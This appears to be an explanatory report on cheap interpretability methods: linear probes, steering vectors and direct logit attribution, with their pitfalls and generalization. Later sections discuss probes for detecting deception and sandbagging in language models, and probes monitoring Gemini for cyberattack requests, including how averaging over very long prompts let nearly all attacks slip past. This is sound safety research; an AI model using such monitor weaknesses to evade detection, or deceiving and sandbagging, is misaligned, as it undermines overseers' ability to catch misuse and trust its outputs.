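# Linear probes, steering vectors and direct logit attribution: cost, reliability and when simple methods suffice

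## Concepts, activations and three questions to ask of them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. Interpretability research studies how the numbers inside the network produce its output, and linear probes, steering vectors and direct logit attribution are among the methods that require the least computation. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, in the model's internal numbers. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to those internal numbers to change what the model writes. Direct logit attribution divides the score of an output word among the parts of the model that contributed to it. None of these methods changes the model's weights, and they need little more than adding and multiplying vectors.

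*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, sorts methods into those that locate something inside a model and those that change the model's behaviour. Probes and attribution belong to the first group, and steering vectors belong to the second. In practice people mix them freely, and often use a direction found with a probe as a steering vector. Whether that is legitimate depends on what each method measures, and explaining that requires a description of the model's internal structure.

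### From a prompt to a score

In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, prompts like "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The model should continue with a word like "great" after a favourable review and "terrible" after a hostile one.

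The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token it looks up a vector, the embedding, which has 768 coordinates in GPT-2 small. The vectors then pass through the layers, each of which has two blocks. The attention block has several attention heads that move information between positions. For example, a head at the final "is" can bring over information from "incredible". The feed-forward block works on each position separately.

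Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and the running sum at a token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and whatever a layer adds stays there for later layers unless one of them cancels it. At the last position the final vector is therefore

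$$x_{\text{final}} = x_{\text{embedding}} + \sum \text{(attention head outputs)} + \sum \text{(feed-forward outputs)}.$$

An activation, in this report, means the vector at one token position and one layer.

The model turns the last activation into a prediction in two steps. It first normalises the activation, which in GPT-2 means subtracting the average of the coordinates, dividing by their standard deviation and applying a learned rescaling and offset. (Newer models such as Llama 2 skip the subtraction.) The model then multiplies the result by the unembedding, a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the normalised activation by the column for "great" gives a single number, the logit of "great".

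The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a logit means little on its own and researchers usually work with differences between logits. If "great" has a logit of 14 and "terrible" has a logit of 12, the model gives "great" about 7.4 times the probability of "terrible", since $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

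Direct logit attribution follows from the fact that the last activation is a sum. Its product with the "great" column is therefore also a sum, with one term for each head and each feed-forward block. Normalisation complicates this because its divisor depends on the whole activation. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out that the step becomes linear if one treats the divisor as a constant.

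### Concepts and directions

A concept here is any property of a text or an answer that someone can label, such as positive or negative, true or false. The choice of labels can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe a small model of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the labels were changed to "my piece" and "your piece", which, unlike black and white, matched the way the network stored the position.

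A direction is a vector of length one in the space of activations. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write its two uses side by side. To read along a direction $w$, one multiplies it with the activation $h$ coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, which gives a score $w^\top h$. To push along it, one replaces $h$ with

$$h + a\,\|h\|\,w,$$

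where $a$ is the steering strength and $\|h\|$ the length of the activation. A strength of 0.1 is then always a push one tenth as long as the activation itself.

The simplest method for finding a direction, the mean difference, subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive examples and scales the result to length one. Tigges and colleagues compared it with four other methods, using adjectives from their review template. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. A similarity of 1 means the directions are identical, and a random direction scored about 0.02 or less.

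The linear representation hypothesis holds that a single direction can capture a concept. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Smith distinguished a weak version, in which some concepts are directions in activation space, from a strong version, in which all of them are. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) softens the strong version to "all or the vast majority" and adds that real directions can drift between layers or languages. Researchers have since found counterexamples to the strict "all", which are covered in the discussion of steering vectors.

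Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute the weak version, because a defender can always reply that a failed concept was not among the "some". By their count, 447 papers used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, up from 2 in 2022, and a good part of this literature invokes it mainly to justify a linear method. They propose that every such claim name its model, layer, concept and dataset, and state whether the concept can merely be decoded from the activation or whether later computation uses it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, also distinguish storing features linearly from being able to decode them linearly. So "truth is a direction" is at best shorthand for a much narrower statement about one model, one layer and one set of labelled texts.

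### Three questions about one review

With the film review in hand, the three methods answer these questions:

- Can one read the sentiment from the activation? (linear probe)
- Does the output change when one pushes the activation along the sentiment direction? (steering vector)
- Which components supplied the score of "great" over "terrible"? (direct logit attribution)

Sentiment is easy to read from a model's activations. Tigges and colleagues projected tokens of ordinary web text onto their sentiment directions in GPT-2 small and kept the top and bottom 0.1%. GPT-4's labels matched the direction's for 89% of these tokens when the direction came from a trained probe, and for 80% when it came from the mean difference. These tokens are the clearest cases, and most words are roughly neutral.

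Changing the activations along the direction also changes the model's output, though not reliably. When the researchers added negative multiples of the direction while GPT-2 small continued a glowing review, the continuations gradually turned hostile. Because a large change can produce activations that the model never has in normal use, they also ran a gentler test on Pythia-1.4b, a larger open model. They took pairs of texts with opposite sentiment and exchanged only the part of the activation that lies along the direction. With the probe's direction, the exchange reversed the model's preference in 86% of the template reviews but only 17% of short phrases from real film reviews. A direction trained specifically for its causal effect reached 100% and 54%, and a random one stayed below 1%.

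Direct logit attribution instead gives a list of components. In GPT-2 small, four heads in layers 8 to 10 had the largest direct effect on the choice between "great" and "terrible". Part of what these heads write comes from two heads in layer 7, which collect the sentiment of "incredible" and "enjoyed" and add it to the residual stream at the second "movie", a word with no sentiment of its own. Two of the later heads then read it from that position. Direct logit attribution counts only what components add at the final position, so it omits this contribution from the layer-7 heads, although replacing their outputs shifted the logit difference by 7% and 4%.

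So a probe can succeed at a place that attribution does not highlight, and a direction that detects sentiment well may have only a weak effect on it in natural text. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) considers a model that answers toxic text with a harmless continuation. Tracing the score of the harmless word explains the reply but not how the model registered the toxicity, so the paper traces the score of a toxicity probe instead. Conversely, *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a readable concept may be a by-product with no influence on the output. Reading and steering together are therefore a stronger test than either alone.

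### Yardsticks

The usual measure for probes is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If one picks a positive and a negative example at random, the AUROC is the probability that the probe gives the positive one the higher score. Suppose three positive reviews score 4, 3 and 1 on a probe, and three negative ones score 2, 0 and −1. The positive review scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 1 against 2, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

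AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks examples. With a cut-off of 3.5, the same probe would classify only four of the six reviews correctly, but its AUROC would still be 0.89. Anyone who deploys a probe as an alarm also has to choose a cut-off, which AUROC does not provide.

Researchers measure the effect of steering as the change in an output's probability or in a logit difference. The logit difference is more sensitive than a count of changed answers. If steering lowers the logit difference between "great" and "terrible" from 2 to 0.5, "great" falls from 88% to 62% of the two words' combined probability. "Great" is still the more likely word, so a count of changed answers would stay at zero.

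A hard enough push changes almost anything, which makes the effect on the target meaningless without some measure of collateral damage. Sadeghi and Becker use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on neutral text. They run the model on sentences that have nothing to do with the concept, once with the push and once without, and compare the two probability distributions over the next token:

$$\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_v p_0(v)\,\ln\frac{p_0(v)}{p_T(v)},$$

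where $p_0$ is the distribution without the push, $p_T$ the one with it, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The average over all the sentences is the side effect, in units called nats. Zero means that the push left the predictions as they were. If two words had a probability of one half each and the push moves them to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.02 nats; at 0.8 and 0.2 it is 0.22.

Sadeghi and Becker compare all their directions at the same level of side effect, so that none looks better just because it disturbs the model more. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) includes a related measure, the KL divergence divided by the size of the effect. Sadeghi and Becker acknowledge that neutral text is an imperfect control, since two pushes with equal divergence on encyclopedia sentences may disrupt the task itself to different degrees.

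### What "reliable" can mean

People call a method reliable for three separate reasons: it gives the same result when repeated, its result holds on new data, or it describes causes accurately.

Repetition is the least demanding check. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which concerns automatic scores for explanations of a model's features, recommends running an evaluation several times with one part of the setup varied, such as the text corpus, and checking how well the scores agree. It treats agreement as necessary but not sufficient for validity. A probe, for example, can give consistent results because it relies on the same irrelevant cue every time.

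New data is a harder test. In the sentiment experiment, the result fell from 86% on templated sentences to 17% on natural ones.

Causal claims are harder still to establish. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with refusal, where a model declines a request. An accurate probe shows that one can decode refusal from a layer, but some earlier concept may drive both the activation and the refusal. If changing the activation changes the refusal rate, the activation has an effect under the conditions tested. This does not show that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of jailbreak, the prompts people write to get around refusals.

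Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, checked one result in all three ways. They instructed Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual statements deceptively and studied a probe that decodes truth from its activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation with a few features from a large learned dictionary. They ranked these features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features.

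The researchers then removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that appeared on both lists changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing an equally large set that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The order was the same across five random seeds. It also held when the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, though the gap narrowed to 12% against 9%.

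Removing the features is an intervention, so its effect on the answers is causal, but how to label the features is less obvious. In a set of 800 statements, removing the 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the model's accuracy did not rise. The features pushed the model towards saying "True" whether or not the statement was true.

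## Linear probes: how they are fitted and what a high score proves

Fitting a linear probe requires labelled texts, access to a model's activations and a few lines of standard statistical code. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the texts and interpreting the probe's score.

### The procedure

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied whether Meta's LLaMA-2 models distinguish true statements from false ones. They followed the usual steps:

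1. Collect labelled texts, here short statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" (false).
2. Run the model once on each text, without training it, and store its activations.
3. Choose a layer and a token. In the model with 13 billion parameters they used layer 15 and the full stop that ends the sentence.
4. Fit the probe's weights on part of the texts, here 80%.
5. Score the probe on the rest.

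A probe's results depend on which token's activations it uses. Marks and Tegmark chose the full stop because they had found, using activation patching (copying activations from one run into another), that the activations there influenced the model's answer. Activations at the word before the full stop sometimes grouped by word, so statements ending in "China" lay close together whether they were true or false. Other researchers average the activations over all tokens.

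Trying 29 layers and reporting the best test result can inflate the score, because the best result is partly luck. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, avoided this when they probed Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for ten emotions. They chose layer 11 by cross-validation, which means fitting the probe on four fifths of the training texts, scoring it on the remaining fifth, and repeating until each fifth has been used for scoring. At that layer, the cross-validation accuracy was 65.6%, and the accuracy on separate test texts was 63.6%.

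### Three ways to fit the weights

Every linear probe computes a score $w^\top x + b$, where $x$ is the activation, $w$ the weights and $b$ a constant that sets the cut-off. Fitting methods differ in how they find $w$.

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability and looks for the weights that make the correct labels most probable. With a ridge penalty it minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2,$$

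where $n$ is the number of training texts and $y_i$ is $+1$ for a text with the concept and $-1$ for a text without it. The sum is large when scores have the wrong sign. The ridge penalty grows with the length of $w$, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

The mean-difference probe needs no optimisation. Its weights are

$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-,$$

where $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples. The Fisher discriminant, also called linear discriminant analysis, corrects this for the way activations vary among examples with the same label:

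$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within the two classes. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, the mean difference was $(2, 1)$, and the variance within each class was 1 for the first coordinate and 4 for the second. The Fisher weights are then $(2, 0.25)$, because the second coordinate is a noisy guide. If the activations follow a bell curve, this correction raises the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.93.

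A good classifier may still point in a misleading direction. Marks and Tegmark describe a model that stores truth along one direction and some unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from the unrelated feature, which improves the classification but moves $w$ off the truth direction. The mean difference stays on it as long as the unrelated feature is equally common among true and false statements. (Whether this makes it the better steering direction is a separate matter, discussed later.)

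### More coordinates than examples

Bollepally and colleagues had 3,200 training texts, slightly more than the 3,072 coordinates in a Llama-3.2-3B activation. Many probing datasets have fewer texts than the activation has coordinates. A linear classifier can then almost always separate the training texts perfectly, even if the labels are random, so accuracy on the training texts is uninformative.

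Logistic regression without a penalty also has no solution in this case. Once some $w$ separates the two classes, doubling it lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without limit, and their direction increasingly depends on the few examples closest to the boundary. A ridge penalty restores a finite solution. As $\lambda$ becomes very large, the direction of $w$ shifts from fitting those few examples toward the difference between the class means. The Fisher discriminant has a similar problem because it requires inverting a covariance matrix. For 3,072 coordinates, that matrix has 4.7 million distinct entries, and it has no inverse when there are too few examples.

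In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) choose the penalty $\lambda$ separately for every model, layer and concept. They use 64% of the texts for training, 16% for validation and 20% for testing. They rescale each coordinate to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, using only the training texts, and fit the probe with a range of $\lambda$ values. They keep the $\lambda$ with the highest validation accuracy and refit on the training and validation texts together. They then convert the weights back to the original coordinates and scale them to length one. None of these steps is new, and the paper is useful mainly because it measures how much the tuning matters.

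Tuning the regularisation penalty of a logistic probe improves its score by a fair amount. Across six models and six datasets, the tuned probe averaged 86.6% at its best layer, compared with 83.6% for a fixed penalty and 82.7% for the mean difference, which only subtracts one class average from the other. xRFM, a more elaborate nonlinear method, reached 86.4%. The gap varied greatly by concept. On Llama-3.1-8B, every method scored about 98% or more on statements about cities. On hate speech, the tuned probe reached 77.0%, but the fixed penalty reached only 69.8%, below the mean difference at 70.7%, so a badly regularised logistic probe can do worse than the simpler method.

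Gao and colleagues also checked whether the direction survives small changes in the data. They dropped a random fifth of the fitting texts 20 times and compared the resulting directions. The typical cosine similarity was 0.90 with a tuned penalty and 0.81 with a fixed one, while the mean difference was more stable still. Their theoretical model splits the fitted direction into a part of length $\alpha$ along the true direction and noise of length $\sigma$ at right angles to it. Two probes fitted on separate samples then have a cosine similarity of about

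$$\frac{\alpha^2}{\alpha^2+\sigma^2},$$

which is 0.8 when the noise is half as long as the signal. The model also predicts that accuracy depends on the number of examples per coordinate. In real activations accuracy rose with more examples roughly as predicted, but each test kept the number of coordinates fixed, so it could not show that the ratio is what counts.

### From a score to a claim about the model

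People often move from a probe's score to a conclusion about the model in four steps:

- The probe scores well on held-out texts.
- So the information is present in the activation.
- So the model represents the concept.
- So the model uses the concept to produce its output.

Judging whether a probe scores well requires comparing its accuracy with a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a probe for named entities on BERT, an early Google text model. The probe was 93.5% accurate, but always choosing the most common label would have been 86.1% accurate.

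Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed the objections to the remaining steps. Researchers had taken high scores as evidence of a representation's "quality", "readability" or "usability", often without defining these words. Belinkov concluded that absolute claims about quality are hard to defend, but that relative claims about how easily one can extract a property are reasonable if the study has proper controls.

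### Control tasks and the probe's own learning

The claim that information is present in an activation is very weak if taken literally. If the activation preserves the text, a flexible enough classifier with enough training data can learn any labelling of that text. The score then reflects what the classifier learned, and the model supplied little more than a copy of its input.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a language model with an older architecture than GPT-2 or BERT, for parts of speech. For comparison, they assigned each distinct word a random part of speech and used it in every sentence, so "ran" might always be labelled an adverb. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to encode these random labels, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its label.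 They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. The difference between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its high score on random labels shows that it could have memorised nearly all of the real ones too. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real labels by 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity.

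The control also affected the comparison between ELMo's layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), a difference that earlier work had interpreted as evidence that the first layer encodes grammar better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses the word's identity to predict its part of speech.

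Control tasks soon drew objections. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas its random label never changes, so the control is an unnaturally easy memory test. According to Belinkov, the same paper recommends the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activation holds. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know what the model has already made easy to read, and a powerful probe is poorly suited to that question. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a compromise, which is to count the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. Both the probe's complexity and its errors increase that count.

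Selectivity can also rank probes wrongly. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting scored 74% on the random labels, only 20 points below its score on the real ones. This would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes entirely from the probe. Memorising a label for each word is easier when the activation clearly identifies the word, so this accuracy also depends on the model.

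Control tasks are still in regular use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability, presents them as the standard baseline, and *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) applies random word labels to the features of a sparse autoencoder. Belinkov noted that it was unclear how to extend control tasks beyond single words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) extends them to activations taken from a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching in a given activation will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so the researchers shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than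 position.

A simpler check, used in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), is to shuffle all the training labels and score the probe on correctly labelled test texts. The score should fall to chance. This catches faults in the fitting procedure and unbalanced labels, but it is a weaker test than Hewitt and Liang's because fully shuffled labels follow no rule. Even a probe that could memorise all of them would score at chance on new texts.

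Researchers usually keep probes linear to guard against memorising. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a more principled reason. They prove that, under mild conditions, two models with identical outputs have final-layer activations that differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. A sensible family of probes should be unaffected by such a change of coordinates. The only families that meet this requirement and have limited capacity are polynomials up to some fixed degree, and linear probes are the simplest useful case. Quadratic probes also qualify, and they raised AUROC by 17 to 20 points on a grammatical agreement task involving several tokens. A low linear score therefore does not show that the information is absent.

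### Keywords, topics and other correlated features

A selective probe detects information that is present in the activation, but that information may not be the concept named in the labels. Bollepally and colleagues' emotion dataset includes the sentence "I was scared when I saw a mountain lion", labelled "afraid". A classifier can get this right from the word "scared" alone. They therefore trained a second classifier on word counts, with extra weight for rare words (TF-IDF). It had no access to the language model but reached 54.6%, compared with 63.6% for the probe and 10% for guessing, so vocabulary alone could account for most of the probe's lead over guessing.

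This bag-of-words comparison is now common. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe's score as evidence about the model's internal information only to the extent that it beats both always guessing the most common label and the best text-only classifier. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares its detectors of unsafe prompts with four text-only baselines. One uses only the prompt's length, and the strongest uses short sequences of characters. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the best word-statistics classifier did clearly worse than the probe on the evaluation datasets, so keywords alone do not explain that probe's performance.

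Word counts do not capture other confounds, such as how plausible a sentence sounds. In Marks and Tegmark's Spanish translation statements, truth correlated at 0.95 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 assigned to the text, so a probe trained on these statements could be detecting plausibility instead of truth. Adding "not" reverses the relationship. The model assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in", and the correlation for negated translations is −0.89. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on unrelated text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements were improbable, while the truth probes for the larger models generally did well across datasets, so plausibility does not fully explain the truth probes' results. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge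 that their simple statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

Testing for suspected confounds one at a time is slow. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) propose an encoding probe that handles several at once. It uses ridge regression to predict the activation from known features of the text, the reverse of what an ordinary probe does. The method comes from neuroscience, and *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) had already recommended it as a complement to ordinary probes because it measures how much of the variation in the activations a set of features explains.

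Shen and colleagues first fit the regression with all the features, then remove one set and fit it again. The error measure is the unexplained variance,

$$\text{UV} = 1 - R^2,$$

the share of the activations' variation that the regression fails to predict. If it rises when grammatical labels are removed but word identity remains, the labels explain something that word identity does not. In BERT it did rise. Removing the lexical features raised it more, so BERT's activations depend on both, and more heavily on words.

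An ordinary probe can decode a property that explains little of the variation in a model's activations, which an encoding probe measures. On wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but encoding probes showed that speech sounds explained more of the variation than the speaker did. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to recognise speakers, ordinary probes could still decode speech sounds from the top layers, although these sounds explained almost none of the variation there.

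The encoding probe controls only for the features it includes. Its lexical features were word vectors that stay the same in every sentence, so some of the variance attributed to grammatical labels may come from meaning that depends on context. Larger feature sets also tend to look more important. Explained variance does not measure how much the model uses a feature, since a direction along which activations vary little could still have a large effect on the output.

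### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that a model can encode a property it has no use for. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still distinguish past from present in the networks' sentence vectors with up to 83% accuracy, about the same as for networks trained on mixed tenses. Most of this tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When training began from random word vectors instead, accuracy dropped to between 60% and 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

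Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT uses a property by removing the property from its activations and measuring how much worse BERT then predicted words. To remove it, they trained a linear classifier for the property, removed the directions the classifier relied on, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than always guessing the most common label. Removing any directions might make predictions worse, so for comparison they also tried removing the same number of random directions.

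Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the six properties with a gentler technique. For each label they removed a single direction, the average activation with that label minus the average of the rest. The table gives accuracies in per cent. BERT predicted words with 94% accuracy before any removal, because in this version of the task its input included the word it had to predict.

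| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal (Elazar and colleagues) | After random removal | Word prediction after removal (Dobrzeniecka and colleagues) | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76 | 7 | 12 | 79 | 94 |
| Part of speech, fine | 90 | 12 | 56 | 65 | 94 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92 | 62 | 90 | 87 | 94 |
| Named entity | 94 | 83 | 93 | – | – |
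| Start of phrase | 85 | 94 | 94 | – | – |
| End of phrase | 83 | 94 | 94 | – | – |

A probe finds phrase boundaries with about 84% accuracy, yet removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the harm caused by removal, though six points are too few to establish much about a correlation. The researchers removed the information at BERT's last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted and intervened at earlier layers, removing phrase boundaries had some effect in the middle of the network. So the model may have finished using this information by the last layer, where the probe can still read it.

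The large effects in the original experiment were partly an artefact. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 directions from activations with 768 coordinates, and removing that many random directions did almost as much damage. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran the original technique, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. Their modified version removed only 41 directions for grammatical relations, and random removal then had almost no effect. The results still support the conclusion that BERT uses these three properties, but the estimated effects are much smaller. They did not retest phrase boundaries, for which the original data were unavailable.

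Another limitation, which Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, is that removing a property also removes anything that correlates with it. To check for this, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. This restored most or all of the accuracy for parts of speech but recovered only 74% for grammatical relations, which suggests that the procedure had destroyed other information too.

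Instead of removing a direction, researchers can add it to the activations. Marks and Tegmark took the mean difference between the activations of true and false statements about cities, including negated ones, and added it to the activations of false statements about Spanish words. They then measured how far this moved the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE" towards its preference for true statements. On this scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats a false statement just like a true one. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 0.85, and 0.97 when they subtracted the direction from true statements. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more systematic tests of this kind, covering four kinds of truth probe in 48 combinations of probe, model and dataset.

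Successfully steering a model along a direction supports the claim that the model uses that direction, but does not establish what the direction represents. Marks and Tegmark repeated their test with the mean difference between likely and unlikely text, which classifies true and false statements poorly. This direction still scored 0.70 on false statements and 0.54 on true ones, perhaps because truth and plausibility almost coincide in the Spanish translations.

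## How well probes hold up on new data

Researchers usually test a probe on the same kind of texts it was trained on. Once the probe is in use, the topic, style and length of the texts may change, as may the model and the hardware that runs it. Some of these changes barely affect a probe, but others make it useless. Even when a probe still ranks examples well, the score threshold for raising an alarm may stop working.

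### Topic and style

A probe may work nearly as well on a new topic if everything else stays the same. *Rift* (2026) used logistic probes to separate honest answers from lies in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The answers covered twelve facts each from geography, science and history, and a probe trained on any one subject had an AUROC of 1.0 on the other two. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, so the probe may have learned the template rather than anything about deception.

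Probes have more trouble when the situation changes. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect strategic deception. Yoo and Skapars (2026) reused four of their datasets in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, with GPT-4o labelling each of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers as honest or deceptive. They trained a logistic probe on the dataset of role-playing scenarios, using the average layer 15 activation over each answer, and tested it on the other three. Two of these involve insider trading, and the third involves sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

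The probe's AUROC was 0.87 on one insider-trading dataset, 0.71 on the other and only 0.61 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the new datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95. The activations therefore contained the information needed for classification, but the direction learned by the original probe did not fully generalize.

To find a direction that would transfer, Yoo and Skapars then split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. They searched for a small set of components on which a probe fitted only to role-playing data would work on the new datasets. With about 15 components, AUROC rose to 0.93 on the harder insider-trading dataset and 0.83 on sandbagging. The search used labels from the new datasets to choose the components, so these figures are upper bounds. To avoid using these labels, the researchers had a language model describe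 what each component distinguishes and rate how widely that contrast would apply. A probe on the 19 best-rated components reached 0.88 on insider trading and 0.66 on sandbagging. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) reports a similar benefit from restricting probes to the main directions along which a model's personas differ.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 deception probes and attributes 70.6% of the variation in their performance to the design of the system prompt. The training data, the layer and the method of combining tokens mattered much less. Choosing the best single probe raised AUROC by 0.032, and choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper bound, because the researchers matched probes to deception types after seeing the results.

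A probe can also detect something broader than its label. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) fitted one mean-difference direction to ten datasets on regulatory compliance and safety and tested it on an eleventh, repeating this for each dataset. The average AUROC was 0.73, compared with 0.85 for directions fitted to the test dataset's own training texts. A word-count classifier also averaged 0.73. When they withheld all the safety datasets or all the compliance datasets, the direction did no better than chance on the withheld group.

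They also deleted the rule from each compliance text, which contains a rule and a scenario, or replaced it with another rule. The probe's accuracy did not change. It was detecting scenarios that sound like violations, which works only as long as the rules in the new data resemble those in the old.

### Input length

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect misuse of Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on short prompts but also tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a harmful request came before, after or between whole code repositories.

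An ordinary linear probe scores every token and averages the scores:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens and $x_j$ the activation at token $j$. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 10 each, and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 300 tokens the average is 2.7, well above a cut-off of zero. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is −0.999, almost exactly what a harmless prompt would score.

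Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but creates another, because a longer prompt has more chances to contain a harmless passage with a high score. The table shows both kinds of error, in per cent.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
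| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a classification prompt | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 |

An attention probe computes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations. This alone did not help much with long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that computes the weighted average separately in every window of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result. They chose it after comparing test scores, so its measured performance may be slightly too high, but not by enough to explain a fall in the share of attacks missed from 88% to 3%.

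Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory and the researchers had to keep moving them in and out.

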